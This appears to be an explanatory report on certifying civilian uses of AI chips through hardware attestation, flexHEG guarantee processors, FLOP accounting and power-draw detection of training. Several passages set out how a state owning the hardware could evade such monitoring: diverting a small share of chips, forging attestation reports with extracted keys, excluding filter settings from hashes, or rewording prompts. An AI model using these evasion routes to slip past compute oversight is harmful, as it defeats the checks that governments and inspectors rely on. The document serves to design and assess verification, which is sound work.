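# Certifying civilian uses of AI compute through hardware and workload attestation

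## What it would mean to certify a civilian use of AI chips

Certifying civilian AI compute is a proposed form of arms-control verification. A state or company would produce evidence from its chips and data centers, and an outsider would use it to check a claim about what the computing is for. AI compute means the specialized chips that developers use to build and run AI models, and the computation those chips perform. Researchers have been designing the parts of such a scheme since about 2021, but much of the equipment does not exist yet.

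Suppose a state tells a rival that it runs a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, which hospitals use to read scans, drug companies use to screen molecules, and banks and retailers use to answer customers. The rival has little reason to trust this declaration and wants proof. The same chips could help an air force plan strikes or an intelligence agency break into foreign networks, and the building would look the same from outside.

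Here, an AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models and able to exchange data with other chips very fast. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that speed to distinguish AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Nvidia's A100 and H100, from gaming graphics cards, which have slower links. A cluster is a set of AI chips, usually in one data center, that work on shared jobs, called workloads. Some workloads, such as physics simulations, don't involve AI.

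A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. The chips run the model on data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference comes afterwards, when someone gives the finished model a question or an image and the chips compute an answer. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second and kept busy at 40% of that rate, would do 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. It would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, a total that for a while had legal significance in the United States.

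The state in the example is the prover and its rival is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security and uses them for any pair in which one party must show that it keeps a rule and the other checks. The prover can also be a company and the verifier a regulator in the same country. Shavit assumes a prover that might gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. Under that assumption, a signed statement is weak evidence if a dishonest operator could have produced the same one.

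Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared compute, meaning the computing the prover reported, was used as the prover claims. It also has to rule out undeclared compute, which could be unexplained hours on the reported chips or whole data centers that nobody reported. The usual way to support a negative claim such as "no military use" is to account for everything else. Ten thousand chips running through a 30-day month yield 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared medical and commercial jobs account for 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are enough to run more than 400 chips all month on something else. A certificate for one cluster does not rule out hidden data centers.

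### Six claims in one word

The word "civilian" in the declaration covers several claims that need different evidence. The table lists six of them, each with the kind of rule that would depend on it.

| Claim | In the example | What the verifier would have to observe | Rule that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The 10,000 chips stand at the reported address | Serial numbers on site, or signals that place a chip from a distance | Approved sites |
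| User | Hospitals, drug companies, banks and retailers rent the time | Customer accounts, and the owners and paymasters behind them | Approved users |
| Quantity | The cluster did about 3 × 10^25 FLOP this quarter | The number of chips and how hard each one worked | Caps and reporting thresholds |
| Kind of workload | The chips ran inference and no large training run | Power draw, memory use and traffic between chips over time | Sites open to one kind of work only |
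| Identity of model, code and data | The chips ran this scan-reading model, with this training history | Fingerprints of the files on the chips, and training records that someone can check | Approved models; barred data |
| Purpose | The answers went to treating patients and serving customers | Prompts, outputs and what people did with the outputs | Barred outputs |

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. It lets a verifier confirm that two copies match without reading either. A chip's computations don't reveal who pays for its time, so for evidence about users the verifier depends on contracts, identity checks and company registers, as a bank does when it takes on a customer.

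Some of these claims are much closer to practical verification than others. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, identifies several properties that outsiders could verify now or soon: the amount of compute, its split between training and inference, its location, and where the training data came from. The brief also lists the use of a system in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military, among the things that "could be verified", but it gives this item only one line and no method of its own. According to the brief, equipment that operators could add to existing data centers, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, can record energy use and patterns of communication but provides no internal information about the computation.

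Unlike the other five claims, which concern machines, files and contracts, a claim about purpose concerns what people do with a model's output. For example, a model that counts vehicles in satellite images could help a retailer study competitors' parking lots or an artillery staff study a supply depot. The weights, code and power draw would be identical. Shavit likewise concedes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the work differs at most in code and data. With inference on a general-purpose model, even the code can be the same, so only the prompts and answers distinguish the two uses.

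### Rules that stand in for purpose

Anyone drafting a civilian-use rule has to write it about something a verifier can observe, and hope that this tracks purpose closely enough.

The most familiar approach is a list of approved users. In the example, the list would admit named hospitals and companies and exclude the ministry of defense. It fails if an approved company works for the ministry, and a contractor with a civilian name may do a lot of that work. An approved-site rule keeps the chips at an address the verifier knows, perhaps far from any military base. This guards against someone removing the hardware, which is a real worry for a country that sells chips abroad, but it doesn't restrict who logs in over the network.

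A list of approved models is more useful for certifying civilian use when the models are specialized. A program that reads mammograms does little else, so matching its fingerprint gives a verifier some evidence of its purpose. A large language model can use the same weights to draft a discharge letter for a hospital and an operations order for a brigade. Most commercial demand is for general-purpose models like this, and even a perfect fingerprint match gives a verifier little evidence of whether their use is civilian.

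Rules on data ban the material that a military model would need. Baker and colleagues list this among the agreements that their methods might support. States would restrict large models specialized for military purposes, which the rule could define by their training data, such as data on weapons. Baker and colleagues caution that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications. This is a serious limitation because their methods deal with computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They say that a verifier could check a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data but not necessarily one covering all of it, because breaking the rule in the last portion may take very little computation. A state could train a general model on permitted text for half a year under full observation, and would then need to hide only a short run on a few chips to specialize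 it on weapons data.

A ban on certain outputs comes closest to certifying purpose. The operator would promise, for example, that the cluster produces no target lists or working code for breaking into networks. To check this, someone, or software that both sides trust, has to examine what customers ask and what they get back, which in the example includes patients' records and banks' correspondence.

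Rules on the quantity of computing or the kind of workload cannot alone show its purpose. They are useful as support because the verifier can use them to establish how much computing the other evidence has to explain, and drafters can combine them with rules on content. Under Shavit's template for such a combination, a developer that has used more than a set number of FLOP to train a model to write code by reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) must not train it past a set score on a set test.

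A rule may fail to serve its purpose even if a verifier can check it perfectly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. A verifier may prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but it takes a separate analysis to show that this number is relevant to the danger the states had in mind. A civilian certificate is especially vulnerable to this problem because each of the rules above is a proxy for what the rival wants to know.

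### From drones to data centers

The first proposals concerned weapons. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how an inspector could establish whether AI controls a given function of a military machine such as a drone, most obviously the decision to fire. Because no state would open all of a drone's software to foreigners, Mittelsteadt proposed dividing it. Secret parts would become "quarantine zones", where inspectors assume that AI is present. The parts that release weapons would become "verification zones", open to inspection, and inspectors would trace whether commands could reach them from a quarantine zone. To detect software changes after they leave, inspectors could record hashes of the approved code and install a monitor that picks up the faint radiation electronics give off while running,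 since changed software would change the signal. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace what those chips control.

The later schemes for data centers also use hashes and physical emissions, but the object being inspected is different. Mittelsteadt's inspectors knew they were looking at a military machine and wanted to know what ran it.

Two years later, Shavit considered the question for data centers. In October 2022 the US government had barred the sale of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that buyers would use them to develop weapons or commit human rights abuses. Shavit pointed out that such a ban also affects harmless uses. If Washington and Beijing could agree on a set of permitted beneficial uses, and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, the two governments might avoid further restrictions or even reverse some. This is an early form of the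 idea of a civilian certificate. His procedure, in which chips log traces of their activity for inspectors to compare with training records, covers only which large models a developer trains. He says that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, which his system does not cover.

The US government meanwhile tried a rule based on the amount of computation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training computation. At the rates assumed earlier, the 10,000 chips would have to train one model for more than nine months to reach it. The threshold applied regardless of whether a model was for hospitals or fighter aircraft, and the order left AI for military and intelligence purposes to a separate national security memorandum. President Trump rescinded the order on January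 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary review of new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to select the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, through a classified benchmarking process.

### Silos, fermenters and clusters

Arms controllers had dealt with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, many times before AI, with very uneven results. International relations scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain much of this unevenness with two variables.

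Their first variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using the technology for military or civilian purposes. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, whether its military and civilian versions are developed differently, where and how states deploy them, and how fast someone can convert one into the other. For example, a warship has heavy armor and large guns that a freighter lacks. When the two versions look alike, a verifier needs much more information to detect cheating, which means better spies or more intrusive inspections.

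The second is integration, meaning how widely and deeply a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It affects how much an inspection reveals. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but inspectors at a drone factory may learn about a dozen other weapons and several commercial products, because the same parts and methods go into all of them. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look closely, and if integration is also high, a close look reveals more about the country's other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control.

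They tested this on twenty-four armament technologies, some of which, such as long-range rockets, changed position over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. American analysts could now tell them apart in satellite images, and in the arms-limitation talks of that decade the United States stopped demanding inspections.

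The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no standing system of international verification. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and strategy, points out that a missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, in a plant full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls contributed to the lack of a verification system, as the article notes, but the nature of the equipment made those disputes harder to settle.

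An AI cluster is somewhat like a missile silo in that it is easy to find, because thousands of advanced chips draw a great deal of power and need cooling and dense networking. But Vaynman and Volpe's test is whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and nearly every attribute of a cluster makes that hard. Military and civilian clusters use the same chips, and developers train military and commercial models by the same methods. Converting a shipyard takes months or years, while converting a cluster means loading a different set of weights. Deployment is the one attribute that might help, since a state could choose to keep its military computing at separate sites, much as the superpowers came to keep their missiles in silos.

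Clusters rank near the top of the scale for integration. War on the Rocks observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. American policy is increasing this integration. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 tells the national security agencies to work with AI companies to give agency staff wide access to the leading models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same companies sell largely the same models to hospitals and banks.

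Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone, and they suggest that states may do better to regulate behavior, whose effects they can observe, than to limit the technology. Their forecast deserves weight, but it is an extrapolation. Their data set excludes technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so it contains no case that closely resembles a data center full of AI chips.

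Nuclear energy is the precedent that proponents of AI verification prefer. Civilian and military nuclear programs can use the same centrifuges, yet states accept inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest version of that inspection system, although its weaker predecessor repeatedly missed sites that states had not declared. He concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than the problems negotiators managed in the nuclear case. Vaynman and Volpe's account of why nuclear verification worked makes the parallel look weaker. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is largely separate from a state's other activities, so inspectors can examine all of it without seeing much else. They can also measure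 the degree of enrichment, which separates reactor fuel from bomb material. No one has found a comparable measurement of model weights that would separate medical uses from military ones.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Their optimism conflicts less with Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism than it seems to, because the two concern different kinds of rules. A rule on computation might require that a model pass a safety test before release, which a verifier can check without knowing who will use the model. A civilian-use rule does depend on who will use it, which brings it closer to the weapons case, where Harack and colleagues are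 doubtful too.

The two views differ on how much checking must reveal. Vaynman and Volpe assume that to tell military from civilian AI, a verifier needs access to the systems' inner workings, and that states will refuse this access for fear of what else it would reveal. Designers of hardware attestation are trying to limit what verification reveals by having a chip sign a narrow statement about the code it has loaded, while the model and the data stay hidden.

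## How a chip signs a statement about the code it runs

In remote attestation, a processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, and someone checks the record without visiting the machine. Cloud companies use it to reassure customers whose data is stored on servers they don't control. In the example of the 10,000-chip cluster, the rival state would use it to check which programs and models the chips have loaded.

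### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique, permanent secret key into each of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). Nvidia publishes few details of what the H100 does with this key, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced them together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting exchanges between the chip and Nvidia's software. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key. The key can produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with a matching public key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the public key, and a chain of further certificates links it to a root certificate that Nvidia controls.

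When the GPU powers on, it first runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip's components, and that piece checks the one after it. This process, called secure boot, prevents the chip from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed, but it doesn't give an outsider a record of what the chip loaded.

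Measured boot supplies the record. Before each component starts, the processor computes its hash and combines it with a running value in a protected register. If m is the running value, c the new component and H the hash function, the usual update is

m(new) = H( m(old), H(c) )

Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. An operator who loads a forbidden program cannot remove its trace from the register without restarting the machine, because there is no practical way to find an input that brings the hash back to a chosen value.

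The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number into its report and signs the whole report. Without the number, a prover could save a good report, change the software and later send the old report again. On the H100, the report has room for 64 records, which hold the hashes of firmware components and settings. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The chip derives the signing key from its factory secret and the measurements of its firmware.

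*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to software that helps score grant proposals and reduces the verifier's work to three checks. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hashes must match a list of approved values, and the random number must be the fresh one. For an Nvidia GPU, the verifier downloads the approved values from Nvidia and uses another Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It also uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The GPU fails if any hash doesn't match.

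One party can check a report while another acts on it. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the IETF, the internet's main standards body, treats these as separate roles. A treaty could therefore have a joint inspectorate check the reports and pass only a yes or a no to the governments.

Much of this procedure depends on Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key and publishes the approved values. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that anyone able to certify keys in the manufacturer's name could produce valid reports for software that no chip has ever run. A state that already suspects backdoors in foreign chips would have reason to want a jointly trusted design.

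### What Nvidia's hardware can attest today

The hashes in the GPU's report identify the GPU's firmware and settings, but not the AI model or the program that runs it. To identify those, the verifier needs a second report, from the server's general-purpose processor (CPU), which starts programs and sends work to the GPUs.

Recent Intel and AMD CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine, a complete software environment whose memory the CPU keeps encrypted. It is a type of trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the server's operator should be unable to read or alter. The CPU signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with. Nvidia's GPU confidential computing extends the protected area to the GPU, but it depends on the CPU's protection. The CPU and GPU establish shared secret keys and encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU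 blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and almost all of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register space of an H100 in this mode, about 1 in 4,000 locations still returned a value. They asked Nvidia what those locations do.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature for the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. A hospital that rents GPUs can use it to hide patients' records from the cloud company's staff. The rival state could use it to learn which program the hospital runs without seeing the records.

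Until recently the protected area was small. On the eight-H100 server that Gu and colleagues used, confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called the lack of support for multi-GPU work the central limitation, and judged that attestation of AI workloads needed more research and development before regulators could rely on it. The first judgment is out of date. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight B200 GPUs in one server, with encrypted links between them, and repeated the jobs with the protection off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training lost about 10–13%, and one set-up with lower-precision arithmetic took 24% longer. Inference software that had not been adapted could lose 30–40%, but better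 software can remedy that. Lost speed is therefore a weak reason to refuse attested inference on a single server. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the system was secure and did not test its security.

Joining many servers is harder. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly and sends the data to another server. On the system that Asad and Grunseid used, confidential mode blocks this route, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends over an encrypted path that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. A new industry standard would bring network cards into the protected area along with GPUs, but the hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system.

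Nvidia's newest product extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment on this scale. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Nvidia is now producing it. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill 139 such racks.

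Besides valid reports from 139 racks, a verifier would need several things to make a statement about the whole cluster, including a complete list of the chips, fresh reports from all of them covering the same period, protected links between racks, and evidence of which chips exchange data with which. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using encrypted connections to provide that last piece of evidence, because the distribution of keys would show which chips can work together. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) called the existing tools a patchwork and proposed connecting them across a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. Engineers still have to develop some of the protocols, and a treaty could hardly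 require them until standards define them.

An operator could also hide work from the verifier even if every attestation report were accurate. As Gloria Z explains, a report covers one virtual machine, and the operator could start another that runs a different model. The two machines are isolated from each other. If the operator diverted 1% of the cluster, or 100 chips, to undeclared work, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, a threshold in the institute's proposed treaty, in about 290 days at the rates assumed earlier.

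### One report for hospital schedules and strike planning

Consider one eight-GPU server in the declared cluster. The two states have approved an inference program and the weights of a general-purpose language model, and recorded the hashes of both. At startup, the program hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from the approved hash, which is part of the measured software. The verifier sends a random number, the CPU and each GPU return a report, and all the reports pass.

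If the hardware protections hold, the verifier now has good evidence that:

- the processors are genuine and run approved firmware;
- the virtual machine started with the approved inference program;
- the program loaded the approved weights;
- the reports answer today's request and are not copies of old ones.

This identifies the model and code on that server about as reliably as anyone could ask. The reports don't include a customer's name or an address, and locating the server requires separate methods.

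In the morning a hospital manager asks the model to assign 40 nurses to 12 wards so that nobody works two shifts in a row. In the afternoon an air force planner asks it to assign 40 aircraft to 12 targets so that no crew flies two sorties in a row. In simplified form, the evidence before each request is

report = Sign( m(CPU), m(GPU), n )

where the two m values stand for the measurements and n for the verifier's random number. Neither request is an input. Both arrive after the processors have computed the hashes, and if the verifier asks for a new report before each, only n and the signatures change. The encryption that keeps the operator from reading the nurses' names would also keep the verifier from reading the list of targets.

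The approved program could do some of the checking itself. Gloria Z suggests that it pass every request through a filter, keep a log and send suspicious requests to a second sealed system for review. Attestation would then confirm that the program includes the filter, without anyone reading ordinary requests. It would not show that the filter can recognize an air force planner who writes "units" and "sites" instead of "aircraft" and "targets".

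Even the narrower claim about code depends on what the hash covers. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing, heavily stressed settings that a measurement can leave out. If the setting that turns the filter off is outside the hash, the report looks the same whether the filter is on or off. A hash also has little use until an auditor has reviewed the source code and confirmed that it produces exactly the file on the server. Commercial inference programs are complex, and their developers often keep the code secret. Somebody the rival trusts has to see that code, even though an inspector may not need to see the weights or the prompts.

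### FlexHEG, a checker beside the chip

A trusted execution environment can provide evidence of what ran inside it, but it doesn't stop the owner from running something else outside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a device called flexHEG that would monitor the AI chip throughout its use. Its guarantee processor, a small computer beside the AI chip, would read what the chip is doing, check it against agreed rules and sign a certificate if the chip has followed them. The developer's model and data need not leave the device. A secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering.

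Keeping the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip makes it easier to inspect. An AI chip is full of trade secrets, but the designers of a small processor could publish its plans, and inspectors could check randomly chosen samples against those plans. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favor for strong guarantees, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a checkpoint that the guarantee processor can read. They think the network card is the most promising place for the checkpoint, because another company could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip.

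The enclosure's requirements depend on what the chips' owner promises. If the promise covers only past use, the enclosure only has to make tampering visible to a later inspector. If the owner also promises never to use the chips in a certain way, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before an intruder can switch off the checks. In either case, it also has to let out the chip's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for a B200.

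To form a cluster, the operator would declare which devices may exchange data. Each guarantee processor would then create a random key to encrypt its outgoing traffic and send that key, itself encrypted, only to the declared devices. An undeclared chip could receive the traffic but not decrypt it. In a stricter version, the guarantee processors would need an outside body's permission before forming a cluster, which would give that body a record of who is using how many chips.

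The rules would rely on a compute graph, a map of the operations in a job and the data passing between them. A developer could declare the entire graph in advance for a fixed calculation. But in many current models the input determines part of the route through the network, so their developers would have to declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the arithmetic and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip performs ten declared operations a second and that each operation takes a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second. That is too much for every device to keep a complete copy, so the devices would have to divide the checking among themselves.

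Counting FLOP needs much less data, and Petrie and Aarne work out a method in some detail. The difficulty is that chips constantly use one another's results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would pass on a total of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. Each device therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data, here A: 2,000 and B: 1,000. When data arrive, they bring the sender's list with them, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry:

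L(s) = max( own L(s), received L(s) )

L(s) is the count for source chip s, and the sum of all entries is the total count for the result. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still try to hide earlier work by importing the output of one training run as ordinary "data" for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor vouch for outside data, or else delaying its use. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait before any result could be used in another run, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. This would make it much harder to pass off one large training run as several small ones, or as inference.

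A working flexHEG would strengthen claims about quantity, and its designers hope it could also recognize some kinds of workload, such as reinforcement learning. But it would record nearly the same operations on the same weights for the nurses and the aircraft.

Most of this is still a design. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power draw at high resolution. For the rest, they outline a four-part research program costing $10 million to $100 million.

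| Part | What engineers would have to produce | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | Tamper-evident protection that fits existing data centers | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards, then an open design | 12–44 |
| Compute graph | A language for declaring operations, ways to check them, and translation tools | About 24 |
| Rule checking | Programs that test the records against agreed rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

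They expect deployment in two to four years if the parts fit easily into current servers. Building the functions into the AI chips would be more secure, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers began work to displace older ones at the forefront of AI development.

### When the prover owns the machine

All these guarantees depend on keeping the secret keys from the owner. The makers of commercial trusted execution environments designed them mainly to resist someone who controls a server's software. A cloud company can usually rely on locked cages and cameras to stop an employee from physically tampering with the hardware. But a state that certifies its own cluster owns the chips and the building, and may have had unsupervised access to the hardware for months before the first inspection.

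Since 2025, security researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protections of commercial trusted execution environments. With a stolen signing key, the owner could sign a report for the approved hospital program while the chip ran something else, and the report would pass all three of the verifier's checks.

Vendors respond to software flaws with updates, and a verifier can refuse reports from older versions. For physical attacks, the main question is what the vendor claims to prevent. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes an adversary who controls the server, intercepts traffic between CPU and GPU or even removes the GPU, but it excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. They note that dense packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Petrie and Aarne also observed in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim protection against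 sophisticated tampering. This limit is reasonable for a product that protects a hospital from its cloud provider, but it excludes the adversary who matters most for an arms-control certificate. VentureBeat presents encrypted racks as valuable when nation-states launch cyberattacks, but a state that owns the rack can attack the hardware directly.

The designers of verification schemes largely accept the criticism. Petrie and Aarne think that today's trusted execution environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat them. They would use these environments as a stopgap for verification between states. Their own enclosure would not fully solve the problem either. They know of four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for tamper protection, and nobody has publicly broken them, but they expect that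 a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open problem. Gloria Z, however, considers the known weaknesses numerous but fixable, and sees the manufacturer's control of the keys as the harder obstacle.

Petrie and Aarne's best argument is that each chip has its own key and the verifier expects a report from each, so an owner who wanted to free many chips would have to tamper with every one of them, and somebody might notice. This protects better against a secret frontier training run on most of the cluster than against a modest military project. Adapting an existing model to military data could take fewer than the 100 diverted chips in the earlier calculation, which are only 1% of the total. Petrie and Aarne would therefore back up the signed reports with tamper-evident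 seals, intelligence work and independent sensors. The owner would then have to forge the reports and make the electricity readings match them.

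## Measuring computation and telling training from inference

A verifier can check signed reports against physical measurements of the chips. These measurements provide evidence about two of the six claims in a civilian certificate: how much computation the cluster did and whether the computation was training or inference.

### Counting the operations

The total computation of a cluster is the product of four numbers:

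C = N × P × u × t

N is the number of chips and P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. The utilization, u, is the share of that peak the chips reach on average, and t is the time in seconds. For the 10,000-chip cluster over 90 days, this gives

C = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula doesn't include the model's purpose, so the cluster would reach the same total whether it trained a model to find tumors, trained one to find tanks, or spent the quarter answering bank customers' questions. The total also doesn't distinguish training from inference. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, so 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP could either train a model on a given amount of text or run the trained model on about three times as much text.

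Inspectors can count the chips and measure the time. Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, but it depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it encodes them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks for Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the one in the example. The last column applies the formula to 10,000 A100s at 40% utilization for 90 days.

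| Number format on the A100 | Peak, in trillions of operations a second | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 6.1 × 10^23 |
| TF32, a reduced-precision format | 156 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The same chips can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of 32. A treaty that caps computation has to specify the format or set a conversion rate between formats. It also has to specify whether the cap counts every operation the chips execute or only those the training method requires, because chips sometimes repeat work.

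Utilization is the hardest factor to establish from outside. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2.3 × 10^25. O'Gara and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which meters built into the chip record clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the readings.

The verifier can check compliance with some rules without knowing utilization. Even if all 10,000 chips ran at peak speed for 90 days, they would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who trusts only the chip count and the number format can therefore be sure that this cluster stayed below 10^26 FLOP in the quarter.

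*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version of compute accounting based on chip-hours. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. At 40% utilization, the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example amount to about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half a percent of 10^26 FLOP. This would convince a rival who fears a secret frontier training run, but not one who fears military inference, which doesn't require a total anywhere near 10^26 FLOP.

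A power meter might seem to offer an independent check on the total, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested how far this works. In simplified form, the energy E that a chip uses is

E = r × C + E₀

where r is the average energy per operation, C the number of operations and E₀ the energy that goes to everything else. The meter gives only E. On the A100, r ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of the number format and partly because of the values the chip was multiplying. The same energy reading could therefore fit very different amounts of work.

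The bound is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't exclude, relative to what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case it was 1.16, even assuming that the declared work ran in the declared format. The researchers' own trial hid 0.41. If the verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware and knew the chips' clock speed, the bound would fall to about 0.34. With further restrictions on the kind of work a cheater would hide and on the chips' idle power, it reached 0.059. Nobody can yet measure the clock speed in a way that a suspicious verifier could rely on, so the bounds of 0.34 and 0.059 describe what a meter might contribute later.

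If these ratios held for the cluster in the example, the hidden operations over 90 days would range from about 4.6 × 10^24 in the best case to about 9 × 10^25 in the worst, which is nearly three times the declared total. The energy figures come from the internal energy counters of a few A100s under laboratory conditions, so they give only the order of magnitude. Still, a verifier could estimate the amount of computation better by counting chips than by reading the electricity meter.

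### Why training leaves a different trace

Power readings are more useful for telling what kind of work the chips are doing. A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, layer by layer, to get outputs. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Then they update the weights and start on the next batch. Inference needs only the forward pass.

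The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much as inference on the same text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) regard this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to conceal training. An operator can shift the energy use to another time but can't eliminate it without training less.

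During the weight update, the chip reads and rewrites many numbers in memory but does little arithmetic on each. Its arithmetic units mostly wait for data, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update is the most distinctive feature of training.

Traffic between chips also creates a rhythm in power draw that instruments can detect from further away. In large training runs, the chips usually work on different examples and must combine their results before updating the weights. Power rises while they compute and falls while they exchange data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of this cycle at about one second. Because the chips work in sync, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them, enough that data center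 and grid operators treat it as an engineering problem.

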